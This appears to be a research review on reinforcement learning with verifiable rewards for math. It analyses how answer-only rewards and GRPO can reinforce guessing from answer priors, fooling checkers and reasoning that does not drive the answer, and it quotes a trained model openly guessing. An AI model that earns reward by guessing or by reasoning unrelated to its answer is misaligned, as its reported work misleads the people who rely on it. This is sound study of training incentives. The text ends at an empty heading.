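# Guessing final answers in math reinforcement learning, and shifted answer distributions as a test of reasoning

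## How math training is scored, and what counts as a guess

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose results a computer program can check. In mathematics, developers give a model many problems with known answers, let it write several solutions to each, and adjust it so that solutions ending in the right answer become more probable. OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 were the first models trained successfully with the method, and the rest of the industry soon adopted it. The program usually checks only the final answer, which makes marking easy but also means that a model can be rewarded for an answer it never worked out.

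Suppose a model is asked how many real numbers x satisfy x⁴ + x² = 20. In one response, it sets u = x², rewrites the equation as u² + u − 20 = 0, factors it into (u + 5)(u − 4) = 0, and discards u = −5 because the square of a real number cannot be negative. That leaves x² = 4, so x is 2 or −2, and the answer is 2. In another response, the model notes that the equation has degree four and that counting questions like this usually have small answers, and says that 2 seems likely. Both responses end in 2 and receive the same reward.

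### From problem to reward

The model in training is called the policy because reinforcement learning treats it as a rule for acting. Given a problem, it assigns a probability to every possible response. A rollout is one complete response sampled from the policy. Two rollouts for the same problem can differ widely, as the two above do. The text before a rollout's final answer is the chain of thought. Each problem has an entry in an answer key, which gives the correct final answer but not necessarily a worked solution.

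An automatic checker compares the rollout's final answer with the key. Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of a textbook on training language models, gives the example of adding up the primes below 20. The model writes its answer inside a box. The checker extracts that answer, "regardless of how the model arrived at it", and compares it with the correct sum, 77. A match earns a reward of 1.

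Scoring in real training runs is hardly more elaborate. *Where Groups Split* (2026) describes a run that uses DAPO-Math, a public collection of 17,398 problems with integer answers. The checker takes the last boxed integer in the response, or the last integer if the response has no box. An exact match scores 1 and anything else scores 0. The checker doesn't reward format, penalize length or give credit for intermediate steps. A response containing only "2" would therefore earn full reward on the problem above.

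This is an answer-only reward. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, make this explicit by giving each response two marks, one for whether its chain of thought is logically accurate and complete, and one for whether its final answer is correct. The reward equals the mark for the answer.

Training still has to turn these ones and zeros into changes to the policy. A success is much more informative on a problem that the policy nearly always fails than on one it nearly always solves. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, accounts for this by sampling a group of rollouts for the same problem and using their average reward as a baseline. Each rollout then gets an advantage, a number that is positive if the rollout did better than the average and negative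 if it did worse. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, estimates the baseline with a second network about as large as the policy, which GRPO does not need. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the textbook that contains Lambert's chapter, stresses that the advantage measures a response only against other responses to the same prompt.

Suppose the policy produces eight rollouts for the equation above. Two derive 2, one guesses 2, and five end in 0, 1 or 4. The average reward is 3/8, so the three rollouts that end in 2 receive the same positive advantage and the other five receive the same negative one. When only the final answer earns reward, GRPO applies a rollout's advantage to every token in it (a token is a word or piece of a word). Training therefore increases the probability of the factoring in the two derivations and of the remark about small answers in the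 guess. If one of the five failures factored the equation correctly and then miscounted at the last step, training makes both the correct steps and the mistake less likely. If all eight rollouts had ended in 2, every advantage would have been zero and the rewards would not have changed the policy.

*DeepSeekMath* also tried an alternative called process supervision, in which another model scores each step of the solution. The guess and the derivation could then receive different scores. But this method needs a model that can judge steps reliably, whereas checking an integer against a key takes only a simple comparison.

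Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, use the term "spurious advantage" for the part of the training signal that comes from successes without reasoning. In their account, the guess rate is the probability that a policy gives the right answer to a problem when it has not reasoned its way there. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random picking gives a guess rate of 1/4. On a problem with an open answer, the rate depends on how often the policy's most frequent answers happen to be right.

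An answer-only reward also gives a policy no incentive to answer "I don't know". That response scores 0, the same as a wrong answer, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected reward. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, quote a model trained with such a reward on DAPO-Math. Stuck on one problem, it wrote "Maybe the answer is 2", and on another it cited time constraints and announced a guess of 1. They trained this model with MaxRL rather than GRPO, but the incentive is the same. The quotations are hand-picked, so they show that trained models do guess openly, but not how often.

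### Three meanings of "genuine reasoning"

"Genuine reasoning" covers at least three properties, and a response can have some of them without the others. Saying that only the response that factored the equation contains genuine reasoning is therefore ambiguous.

An answer can be a guess even if the written steps are valid, meaning that each is true and follows from what came before. Suppose a response sets u = x², obtains u² + u − 20 = 0, notes that only a non-negative u gives a real x, and then answers 2. Every step before the answer is correct, but the response never solves for u. If the policy favours 2 for any question beginning "how many real numbers", it may have given that answer without computing anything, and would have given it with the algebra deleted. Wen and colleagues would fail this response because they require completeness as well as accuracy. But even a complete derivation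 can have no effect on the answer, if the answer was already fixed before the policy wrote the derivation.

Causal dependence is a different property, which holds when cutting or altering the reasoning would change the final answer. For example, a model might write that half the roots of any equation are real, that this equation has four roots, and that the answer is therefore 2. The rule is false, and the model never counted the real roots of this equation. The answer still depends on the text, because if "four" were changed to "six", the response would presumably end in 3.

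Finally, the model may have computed the answer, perhaps without writing the computation down. A language model does a lot of arithmetic on its internal activations before it emits each token, and some problems are easy enough to solve that way. Such a model might write only that it will think carefully, and then answer 2. There are no written steps to check, and deleting the sentence would not change the answer. But the model did solve the problem, and it would answer 4 if given a similar equation with four real solutions.

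Trained models provide approximate examples of each separation. Wang and colleagues describe a half-billion-parameter model, trained with GRPO, that was asked to express b members of the US House of Representatives as a percentage of all 435. It correctly derived 100b/435 but chose option B instead of the correct option, A. They interpret this as a sign that training had reinforced a habit of picking letters without following the derivation. This is plausible, but such a small model may simply be bad at matching expressions to letters.

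Their other example shows how hard it is to judge validity. The model had to find the largest factor of 54,321 other than 54,321 itself. Wang and colleagues describe its derivation as correct, and the answer, 18,107, is right. But the derivation includes the false claim that 18,107 is prime (it equals 19 × 953). The error doesn't affect the answer, because dividing 54,321 by its smallest prime factor, 3, is enough to find it.

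The best evidence for unwritten computation comes from Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They distinguish reasoning that affects the answer from reasoning that lets a reader recover the answer, and note that either can occur without the other. On 40 puzzle and math tasks, they cut the chain of thought short at successive points and forced the model to answer. After training, the cuts barely affected the answer on many tasks, which suggests that the model had settled on it before it began to write. Where the written reasoning neither affected the answer nor let a reader recover it, models trained to answer directly reached similar accuracy. Some of these tasks ask for a transformed matrix, and a preference for popular answers seems unlikely to produce the right matrix very often, so a model whose answer doesn't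 depend on its chain of thought is not necessarily guessing.

### Guessing, remembering, copying and fooling the checker

Guessing here means relying on an answer prior, which is the policy's tendency to favour certain answers based only on a problem's appearance or type. For example, the phrase "how many real numbers" suggests a small integer, whatever the equation. This tendency helps because answers in math datasets cluster on a few values.

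A policy can settle on an answer such as 2 and then write algebra that appears to lead to it. A guess can also be partial. In x⁴ + x² = 20, every solution x comes with its negative, and 0 is not a solution, so the number of real solutions must be 0, 2 or 4. A policy that establishes this and then picks 2 has done some of the math and guessed the rest from its prior.

Trying out candidates is not always guessing either. Someone solving x⁴ + x² = 20 who tests x = 1 and x = 2, finds that 2 works, adds −2 by symmetry and stops has not shown that there are no other real solutions. They can complete the argument by noting that x⁴ + x² increases for positive x, so it equals 20 at only one positive value. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*. They define a "solution hack" as a correct answer in which a shortcut replaces the ability the problem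 is meant to test, and they accept candidate testing where it is a recognised method and the check is conclusive. Their category of "answer guessing" is wider than guessing from a prior, because it includes plausible answers recalled from memory.

Memory differs from a prior because it is tied to a particular problem. A model that saw a competition problem during earlier training may remember the answer even if it is a rare number like 8,317, which a prior would almost never produce. If a problem is newly written and its answer is 2, the model has nothing to remember, but a guess from the prior can still be correct.

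A model can copy an answer only if the answer appears in its input, which can happen when researchers give it part of a solution as a hint. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) describes two precautions against this. A model rewrites each correct solution so that it stops before the final step, and a text search then looks for the answer string in what remains. Without such measures, a model could score well by copying the answer from the hint. A model can copy even an unusual answer, just as it can remember one.

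Fooling the checker means earning reward for a response that a competent marker would reject. If a checker accepted any final line containing the correct number, "2 or 4" could pass. *SanSi* (2026) reports a check for this kind of hedging in a model trained to answer factual questions. The model's answers had grown from 2.6 words on average to as many as 5.5, but not because it was naming several candidates at once, since a grader classed at most 0.7% of the answers as hedged. In mathematics, a strict integer match prevents this hedging. It doesn't prevent guessing from a prior, because a successful guess is a correct answer and the checker is right to accept it.

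Mistakes that cancel out can also produce a right answer. A solver of the equation above might forget the negative root of x² = 4 and wrongly count one solution from x² = −5, which still gives the correct total of 2. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, list such cancelling errors alongside memorised items and lucky guesses as ways to be right without a valid argument. They examined 237 solutions by frontier models to difficult physics questions. Of the 154 with a correct final answer, 130 contained no error and 24 contained at least one. An answer-only reward would have scored all 154 the same. The 24 were not necessarily guesses, since a solution can contain a false step and still reach its answer through real work.

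The main concern here is guessing from an answer prior. Memory, copying and faulty checkers serve as contrasts, because they can produce the same score but call for different remedies. The evidence needs to show how much of its reward a trained model would keep if the likely answers stopped being correct. For example, the equation could be changed to x⁴ − 9x² + 20 = 0, which factors into (x² − 4)(x² − 5) = 0 and has four real solutions, or to x⁴ + 9x² + 20 = 0, which has none. Both look much like the original and are about as easy to solve. A policy that can factor, whether in its written output or in its activations, would still earn reward on them, but one that answers 2 because similar-looking questions usually have that answer would not.

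## Theory: when answer-only reward strengthens guessing

Rewarding only the final answer can produce a policy that factors the equation, or one that answers 2 because 2 is a common answer. Which habit training strengthens depends mainly on how often each is rewarded. A policy with only two options shows why.

### Deriving or guessing

Suppose that a policy either derives an answer, which succeeds with probability s_D, or guesses it, which succeeds with probability s_G. If it derives with probability p, its expected reward is

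p · s_D + (1 − p) · s_G.

Training does not set p directly. It adjusts a number θ (a logit), which the policy converts into a probability by the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). A small increase in θ raises p by p(1 − p) times that increase, and moving probability from guessing to deriving changes the expected reward at the rate s_D − s_G. The reward gradient, meaning the rate at which expected reward rises with θ, is therefore

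p(1 − p)(s_D − s_G).

The factor p(1 − p) is positive unless the policy always guesses or always derives, so the sign depends only on the two success rates. On average, training strengthens guessing only where guessing succeeds more often than deriving. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive the same expression for GRPO in *Rate or Fate?*, with average advantages in place of success rates.

On a hard problem, derivations might succeed 2% of the time and guesses 5%. If the policy derives half the time, the gradient is 0.25 × (0.02 − 0.05) = −0.0075, so training pushes it towards guessing. On an easy problem with the same guess rate, where derivations succeed 90% of the time, the gradient is 0.25 × (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.2125. This push towards deriving is about 28 times as strong as the hard problem's push towards guessing.

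A dataset contains both easy and hard problems, and the policy uses the same parameters for all of them. If its tendency to derive answers were a single number shared by every problem, the updates would add up, and one easy problem would outweigh 28 hard ones. But a policy that can distinguish easy problems from hard ones could learn to derive on the easy ones and guess on the hard ones. Real policies presumably fall somewhere in between, so a policy could have a high average score and still guess often on the hardest problems.

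Ren and colleagues conjecture that answer-only reward explains many of the shortcuts they found in models' answers to science questions, because trying candidates earns more reward than giving up. They did not test this by training a model.

Easy problems can also help reasoning get started. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves this for a one-layer model that has to follow a path through a graph, a task it cannot solve without writing intermediate steps. When rewarded only for the final answer, the model learns to work step by step if enough training problems have short paths, and it can then follow longer paths too. Without short paths, learning becomes infeasible. Guessing is not a serious alternative to reasoning in this task, so the proof does not show that easy problems would lead models to reason instead of guess in other tasks.

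### How early guessing holds back exploration

The calculation above treats s_D as fixed, but training can improve derivations. A policy whose derivations succeed 2% of the time might reach 60% after reinforcing enough good ones. However, it can reinforce only the derivations it samples, and guessing early in training makes these rarer.

When the policy's probability p of deriving the answer to the hard problem is 50%, 1% of its rollouts are correct derivations, and a group of 16 rollouts has a 15% chance of containing at least one. If p falls to 5%, that chance drops to 1.6%. The factor p(1 − p) also falls, from 0.25 to about 0.05. Even if practice on other problems later made deriving the better option here, the policy would return to it only slowly.

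Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, give a formula for the chance that a group changes the policy without containing any example of a rare kind of correct solution. Let μ be the probability that a rollout is correct, τ the probability that it is a correct solution of the rare kind, and N the group size. The chance is

(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N.

The first term is the probability that the rare kind is absent. The other two remove groups in which every rollout is correct or every rollout is wrong, since these produce no update. On the hard problem with p = 1/2, correct derivations make up 1% of rollouts and correct guesses 2.5%, so τ = 0.01 and μ = 0.035. With 16 rollouts, 43% of groups produce an update, and about two thirds of those updates reward only guesses. The probability that a group produces such an update rises from 29% with 16 rollouts to 42% with 64,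 then falls to 8% with 256.

In simpler learners, the starting probabilities can matter even when the better option already earns a higher reward. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) compares two starting points for a policy with three options. In both, the worst option has a probability of 94%. If the best option starts at 5% and the second best at 1%, the policy gets close to the optimum within 100 steps. If those two probabilities are swapped, the policy first moves towards the second-best option. *Small steps no more* (2025) reports a test with four options in which some runs were still stuck after a million steps, though only at extremely high learning rates.

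Random sampling adds another risk. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) proves that natural policy gradient with a badly chosen baseline can, with positive probability, settle forever on an option with reward 0 when the alternative has reward 1. Baselines close enough to the best one prevent this. None of these learners is a language model, but they had an easier task than a policy on the hard problem, where the gradient favours guessing until derivations have improved.

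In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025), Alam and Rastogi trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen language model to find the length of the longest increasing subsequence in a list of 5 to 16 numbers. With an answer-only reward, the model stopped writing a chain of thought after a few updates and gave only short answers. Its majority answers became more accurate than before training, but it remained poor at identifying the subsequence itself.

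The model had apparently learned to produce its short answers with a rule of thumb that used the input, rather than guessing blindly. Alam and Rastogi could predict 74% of the variation in the trained model's answers from features of each list, such as its length and the results of simple greedy searches, but none of the variation in the untrained model's answers. On a second task, choosing the largest set of activities that do not overlap, the same reward improved the solutions themselves. The model's most frequent schedule was exactly right on about 34% of test problems, up from 0.4%. The derive-or-guess model would explain the contrast if a quick estimate initially earned more reward than written reasoning on the first task but not on the second. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

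A more artificial experiment suggests that this can happen quickly. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes GRPO training on a single example, chosen because bare answers to it earned high reward. The average response shrank from 511 tokens to 46 by step 58, mostly in the first 20 steps. Accuracy on math benchmarks dropped only afterwards.

### How much of the reward comes from reasoning

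Even where deriving pays better, some of the reward still goes to guesses. Wang and colleagues calculate how much. Let r be the probability that the policy reaches the right answer by reasoning, and g the guess rate, which applies whenever it does not. Then

success = r + (1 − r)g,

and the share of correct rollouts that come from reasoning is r / (r + (1 − r)g).

When a model picks randomly among four options, g = 1/4. If r = 0.1, the success rate is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.325, so reasoning accounts for 31% of the correct rollouts and lucky guesses account for the other 69%.

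Open answers lower the guess rate but do not make it zero. A policy that picks a random integer from −10 to 10, when the answer lies in that range, is right one time in 21, or 4.76% of the time. Reasoning then produces only 18% of correct rollouts if r = 0.01, but 95% if r = 0.5. The same guess rate can therefore account for most of the reward on a hard problem and little of it on an easy one. A policy that favours common answers could have a higher guess rate, because answers in math datasets cluster.

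Wang and colleagues also use the formula in reverse, to estimate lucky successes from a model's accuracy. An untrained half-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 31.9% on AQuA, a set of algebra questions with five options. If the model picks at random whenever it fails to reason its way to the answer, r must be about 15%, and 53% of its correct answers were lucky. The estimate depends on that assumption, and a model that can rule out two options without solving the problem guesses correctly more than one time in five.

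### The weight of a lucky guess

GRPO does more than subtract the group's average reward. It also divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. With rewards of 0 and 1, this leads to a simple formula. If a fraction q of the rollouts is correct, the average is q and the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)). A correct rollout therefore gets the advantage

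(1 − q) / √(q(1 − q)) = √((1 − q)/q) = √(wrong/correct),

where "wrong" and "correct" are the numbers of such rollouts in the group. By the same steps, a wrong rollout gets −√(correct/wrong). One correct rollout among 16 has an advantage of √15 ≈ 3.87. If eight of the 16 are correct, each has an advantage of 1.

Mroueh (2025) derived these weights in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* and pointed out that they strongly reinforce successes on problems the policy usually fails. This is useful if the rare success comes from good reasoning. But the formula contains only the two counts, so a lone lucky guess gets the same weight, 3.87, as a lone derivation.

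Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a four-option question. A policy that only guesses should get about four of 16 rollouts right, so a group with one success has done worse than chance, but that success still gets the large weight. Such groups are uncommon on four-option questions, where a pure guesser would produce exactly one success in about 5% of groups. If it picked integers from −10 to 10, it would do so in 37% of groups. The largest weights therefore go to lucky guesses more often on small-integer problems than on multiple-choice questions.

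Answer-only reward strengthens the habit of guessing only if guessing does better than the alternative, which is the condition s_G > s_D again. A large advantage on one guess is not enough. Suppose all 16 rollouts guess and one is right. The correct rollout gets an advantage of 3.87 and each of the 15 failures gets −0.26, so the advantages sum to zero. The lucky answer becomes more likely on that problem, but guessing, which all 16 rollouts share, gets no net reinforcement.

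The division does change how much each problem counts. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) proves that, averaged over the group, the positive and negative pushes each equal √(q(1 − q)). Without the division they would equal q(1 − q), which is much smaller when successes are rare. In the example above, the easy problem's push was 28 times as large as the hard problem's. Dividing each gradient by the standard deviation of its rewards, as GRPO does in large groups, reduces that ratio to about 10. GRPO thus gives more influence to hard problems, where guessing is also most likely to win.

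### When correct reasoning still gains

Wen and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion from the same advantages. In the ICLR 2026 version of their paper, they compare responses with correct reasoning to those with incorrect reasoning. Let α be the probability that correct reasoning ends in the right answer, β the same probability for incorrect reasoning, and p_c the probability that the policy reasons correctly. Their main assumption is α > β.

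The average reward is then μ = p_c·α + (1 − p_c)·β. Subtracting it from the expected reward of each kind of response, and dividing by the standard deviation σ, gives the expected advantages:

- correct reasoning: (1 − p_c)(α − β)/σ
- incorrect reasoning: −p_c(α − β)/σ

If α exceeds β, the first is positive and the second negative, so GRPO raises the probability of correct reasoning on average. The proof also assumes a large group that contains both successes and failures. It covers only the training problems and does not guarantee improvement on new ones.

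Wang and colleagues' formula is a special case. It assumes that correct reasoning always gives the right answer and that all other responses are right at the guess rate g. Then α = 1, β = g and p_c = r, and the average reward is r + (1 − r)g. The gap α − β becomes 1 − g, which is still 0.75 on a four-option question, so guessing weakens the signal here but does not reverse it.

Both papers' results therefore depend on reasoning succeeding more often than its alternative. Wang and colleagues expect the gap in success rates to be small when there are few possible answers, which raises g. Wen and colleagues expect it to be small when the model has picked up biases or false beliefs before this stage of training. Such errors can lead to the right answer for the wrong reason, whatever form the answer takes, and training would then reinforce them. Wen and colleagues suspect that this is why DeepSeek's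 R1-Zero, a model trained without worked examples at the start, produced text that was hard to read and mixed languages.

Rad and colleagues studied the same gap in a setting where the checker makes mistakes. The gap is the rate at which the checker rewards good solutions minus the rate at which it rewards bad ones. In theory, good solutions eventually take over if the gap is positive, however small, and bad solutions take over if it is negative. They tested this by adding errors to the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model that was learning to write Python. Its accuracy rose when the gap was positive and fell when it was negative. If the aim is to reward reasoning, a lucky guess in mathematics has the same effect as a checker's mistake, even though the checker is right about the answer.

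β depends on more than the number of options. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, trained models on questions cut down to the correct option and one wrong one, so random guessing would succeed half the time. They tested the models on questions with ten options. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 49.4% if the wrong option in training was one it rarely chose, and 53.2% if it was the most tempting one. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the scores were 39.9% and 47.0%. When the wrong option is tempting, some flawed reasoning that would otherwise have earned the reward leads to that option instead. Training with more options still helped the Llama model, which scored 58.6% after training on the original ten.

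The theorem can hold even on the hard problem, where guessing wins. When the policy derives half the time, 1% of its rollouts are correct derivations, which always earn the reward. Only about 2.5% of the remaining rollouts earn it, so α is far above β. Guesses earn the reward 5% of the time, compared with 2% for attempts to derive and 3.5% for all rollouts. GRPO therefore favours correct derivations and guesses, and discourages failed derivations.

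The outcome depends on whether training can separate good derivations from bad ones, which may begin with the same words and differ only at a later step. If the model cannot yet distinguish them, the many failed derivations make it less likely to start deriving at all. The theorem compares correct and incorrect reasoning, but a policy controls only whether to attempt a derivation.

There is evidence that this separation often fails. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, examined math problems that models initially solved less than 10% of the time. For a half-billion-parameter Qwen model, 30% of these problems earned some reward during training but stayed below 10% to the end. Another 26% improved, and 24% never earned any reward. (The rest did not fall into the same group in all three training runs.)

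The failures were not explained by a shortage of correct rollouts. Chen and colleagues arranged for every group of eight rollouts to contain exactly one correct one, which gives the correct rollout an advantage of √7 ≈ 2.65, and the same problems remained unsolved. GPT-5-mini graded the reasoning in correct rollouts and gave much lower marks on the unsolved problems than on the ones that improved. In one case, the model had to find the volume of a solid region. It described the region as a flat square, calculated an area of 256, divided by 8 without justification and got the correct answer, 32.

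These results also count against the idea that every lucky success makes further ones more likely. Although lucky successes were weighted heavily, the model did not come to give the right answer often on these problems, by guessing or otherwise. With longer training, reward on some of them rose sharply while accuracy on the validation problems fell. The model may have been learning particular answers by then, but other kinds of overfitting would produce the same pattern.

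### SignBalance

Wang and colleagues propose a change to GRPO called SignBalance, which gives every correct rollout an advantage of 1, however rare it is. Each wrong rollout gets minus the ratio of correct to wrong rollouts in the group, so the positive and negative advantages still cancel out. With one success among 16 rollouts, the correct rollout gets 1 and each wrong one gets −1/15, whereas GRPO would assign 3.87 and −0.26.

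SignBalance still counts a guess and a derivation on the same problem equally, because it multiplies every GRPO advantage in the group by the same factor, √(correct/wrong). It does shift influence from problems the policy rarely solves to those it usually solves. That could reduce the reward for guessing, since lucky guesses make up a larger share of successes on hard problems, but it also reduces the reward for rare good derivations.

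Wang and colleagues trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 7,500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and tested it on eight benchmarks. They class the first four below as having few possible answers. DAPO is another variant of GRPO that compares rollouts within a group. Scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | Untrained | GRPO | DAPO | SignBalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
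| SAT-Math | 59.4 | 65.6 | 71.9 | 71.9 |
| AQuA | 31.9 | 29.5 | 36.2 | 35.4 |
| MMLU-math | 52.5 | 52.9 | 55.9 | 54.1 |
| AMC | 6.0 | 6.0 | 7.2 | 10.8 |
| GSM8K | 47.2 | 49.9 | 48.8 | 49.7 |
| MATH-500 | 48.4 | 56.6 | 55.4 | 53.6 |
| Minerva-Math | 8.5 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 8.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 10.3 | 7.1 | 8.5 | 8.8 |
| Average | 33.0 | 34.2 | 36.3 | 36.6 |

SignBalance beats GRPO on all four benchmarks with few possible answers, as the theory of spurious advantage predicts. But DAPO does about as well without this remedy, and better on two of the four. Some of the differences also amount to very few questions. All the SAT-Math scores are multiples of 1/64, which suggests that the test has 64 questions and that SignBalance answered four more correctly than GRPO. For each method, Wang and colleagues report the checkpoint with the best average on these same benchmarks, which tends to inflate every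 score. SignBalance did, however, stay ahead of GRPO through most of training on three of the four benchmarks.

The clearest loss is on MATH-500, where the score falls from 56.6 with GRPO to 53.6. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the answers being open, which leaves little spurious advantage to remove. Alternatively, the model may have learned less from hard problems. The benchmark also draws on the same collection as the training problems, so its answers probably cluster in the same way, and a model that guessed less could lose points without getting worse at mathematics. The score alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

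With a 3-billion-parameter model and a partly different set of benchmarks, the average rose from 42.8 with GRPO to 43.8 with SignBalance. This was smaller than the 2.4-point gain with the half-billion-parameter model, but scores rose on all eight benchmarks. MATH-500, where the smaller model had lost ground, went from 64.0 to 64.8.

Plyusov and colleagues obtained gains with nearly the opposite method, which reduces the influence of problems the policy usually solves so that training does not neglect rare solutions. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of math problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 64.1% to 70.3%. Lucky guesses can also raise this share, since a model has many chances to hit a small integer in 256 attempts. The two results are hard to compare because SignBalance was judged mainly by single-attempt accuracy, but together they make it difficult to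 attribute either method's gains to less guessing.

Wang and colleagues did not test that directly. They say their method leads to more effective reasoning, but admit that they "have not yet quantitatively measured the resulting growth in reasoning ability". Their evidence about the reasoning itself is the two sample questions, on the House of Representatives and the factors of 54,321, where the SignBalance model picked the right letter and the GRPO model did not.

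## Counts: how answers cluster in math datasets

A policy's guess rate on an open-ended question depends on how often each answer appears in the answer key. If every answer were as rare as 8,317, guessing would earn almost no reward. Wang and colleagues counted the answers to the training problems in MATH, the collection of competition problems they used for training with SignBalance, and found that a few values recur often.

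### The shapes of MATH answers

MATH has 7,500 training problems. Wang and colleagues extracted the boxed answer from each official solution, dropped 101 problems because of parsing failures, and sorted the other 7,399 by the written form of the answer. An answer of 5 counts as a small integer whether the problem is about geometry or arithmetic. If a form allows only a limited number of values, they set its guess rate to one divided by that number. Otherwise, they set it to zero. The last column below corrects two of their rates.

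| Form of answer | Problems | Share | Published guess rate | Recounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integer from −10 to 10 | 1,806 | 24.41% | 4.76% | 4.76% |
| Other integer from −100 to 100 | 1,701 | 22.99% | 0.50% | 0.56% |
| Expression | 1,544 | 20.87% | 0 | 0 |
| Larger integer | 1,206 | 16.30% | 0 | 0 |
| Simple fraction | 556 | 7.51% | 1.00% | 0.21% |
| Tuple or list | 270 | 3.65% | 0 | 0 |
| Short decimal | 116 | 1.57% | 0 | 0 |
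| Choice from a listed set | 46 | 0.62% | 20.00% | 20.00% |
| Percentage | 31 | 0.42% | 0.99% | 0.99% |
| Other or empty | 123 | 1.66% | 0 | 0 |

Wang and colleagues call a form "bounded" if its guess rate is at least 0.5%. By their figures, five forms qualify and together cover 4,140 problems, or 55.95% of the set.

Two of the five categories need checking. For medium integers, Wang and colleagues divide by 201, the number of integers from −100 to 100, which gives 0.4975% and reaches the threshold only when rounded up. But the 21 small integers have their own category, which leaves 180 values and a rate of 0.56%. Medium integers therefore qualify, though not by the published calculation.

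Simple fractions fall below the threshold. The definition covers every fraction in lowest terms whose numerator and denominator are at most 20 in absolute value. Wang and colleagues estimate that there are about 100, but there are 127 between 0 and 1 alone, 235 including those above 1, and 470 including negative ones, which gives a guess rate of 0.21%. Without fractions, the bounded share is 48.4%. A slightly higher threshold, such as 0.6%, would also exclude medium integers and reduce the share to 25.4%.

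The bounded share is thus a weak measure of how guessable MATH is. It also doesn't account for how often each value occurs. A guesser who knew the form of every answer and picked evenly among the values of that form would be right on about 1.4% of problems, while one who always answered "2" would be right on 2.69%.

MATH grades its problems from Level 1 to Level 5, and the published bounded share falls from 69.2% at the easiest level to 45.9% at the hardest. Wang and colleagues conclude that lucky guesses distort training most on easy problems, which a policy is most likely to solve early on. But under their own formula, lucky guesses make up a larger share of the reward where reasoning rarely succeeds, which suggests that the distortion is greater on hard problems. Even if guess rates were 50% higher on easy problems, that would probably not outweigh the difference in how often reasoning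 succeeds.

### Guessing without reading the question

The 2.69% for "2" corresponds to 199 problems. This is the highest score a policy can get by giving the same answer to every problem.

Wang and colleagues also state that drawing at random from the ten most common answers "reaches 20.6%", but that figure is the share of problems whose answer is one of the ten. A random draw is right on a tenth of those problems, so it scores 2.06% overall, less than always answering "2". The hundred most common answers cover about half of the problems, but a random draw from them scores about 0.5%.

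Coverage matters when a policy gets several attempts at the same problem, as it does in GRPO. If all 16 rollouts in a group drew at random from the ten most common answers, about 17% of groups would contain at least one correct answer. GRPO would then update the policy on about a sixth of the problems, even though the guesses didn't depend on the problem text.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless set the score from random guessing at zero for MATH-500, which comes from the same collection. This makes little difference to overall scores of around 50%, but it could matter on the hardest problems.

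### Guessing after reading the question

A policy does read the question, and can adjust its guess accordingly. Let x stand for the features of a question that a guesser takes into account, such as its opening words or its topic, and let P(a | x) be the share of questions with those features whose answer is a. The best guess for such a question is the commonest answer among them, and its success rate is

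g(x) = maxₐ P(a | x).

Averaging over all questions gives the best guess rate for the dataset:

G = Σₓ P(x) · g(x).

G is never lower than the score of the best fixed answer, because a guesser can always ignore x. It is higher if the most common answer differs between kinds of question. Suppose a dataset has 100 counting questions, 20 of them with the answer 2, and 100 probability questions, 15 with the answer 1/2 and none with the answer 2. Always answering "2" scores 10%, while answering "2" to counting questions and "1/2" to probability questions scores 17.5%.

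In MATH, "2" is the answer to 199 of the 1,806 problems with small-integer answers. A guesser who knew the answer was a small integer would be right 11% of the time by saying "2", more than twice the 4.76% in the table. A problem's wording only partly reveals whether its answer is a small integer. "How many" means the answer is a non-negative integer, but it can run into the thousands. "How many real numbers x satisfy" narrows the range much further. "Find the probability" restricts the answer to values from 0 to 1, which leaves 127 of the 470 simple fractions, and 1/2 is presumably more common than 11/17. "Find the remainder modulo 7" allows only the integers from 0 to 6, so even a uniformly random guess is right 14.3% of the time.

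Researchers met the same problem earlier in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about photographs. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) found that "2" was the right answer to 39% of the questions beginning "How many" in a popular dataset. Always answering "yes", the most common answer overall, scored 27%. A model trained only on the questions scored 48%, while the best model that also had the photographs scored 60%.

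Goyal and colleagues also point out that balancing the answers across a whole dataset would not solve this. The answer was "yes" for 98% of questions beginning "Is there a clock" and "no" for 69% of those beginning "Is the man standing". A dataset could contain equal numbers of each answer, and the answers could still be easy to guess from the first few words of the question. Checks of math datasets likewise have to look at the spread of answers within each kind of question.

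The comparison is limited because a model that isn't shown the photograph can only guess how many dogs are in it, while a math question contains everything needed to solve it. If x included every detail of the question, g(x) would be 1, so the definition is useful only if x is restricted to features that do not amount to a solution. Very detailed features can also leave a group with only one question, whose answer is then the group's most common answer and always counts as a correct guess. To avoid this, one can choose the best guess for each group on one set of problems and score the guesses on another.

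### Other datasets

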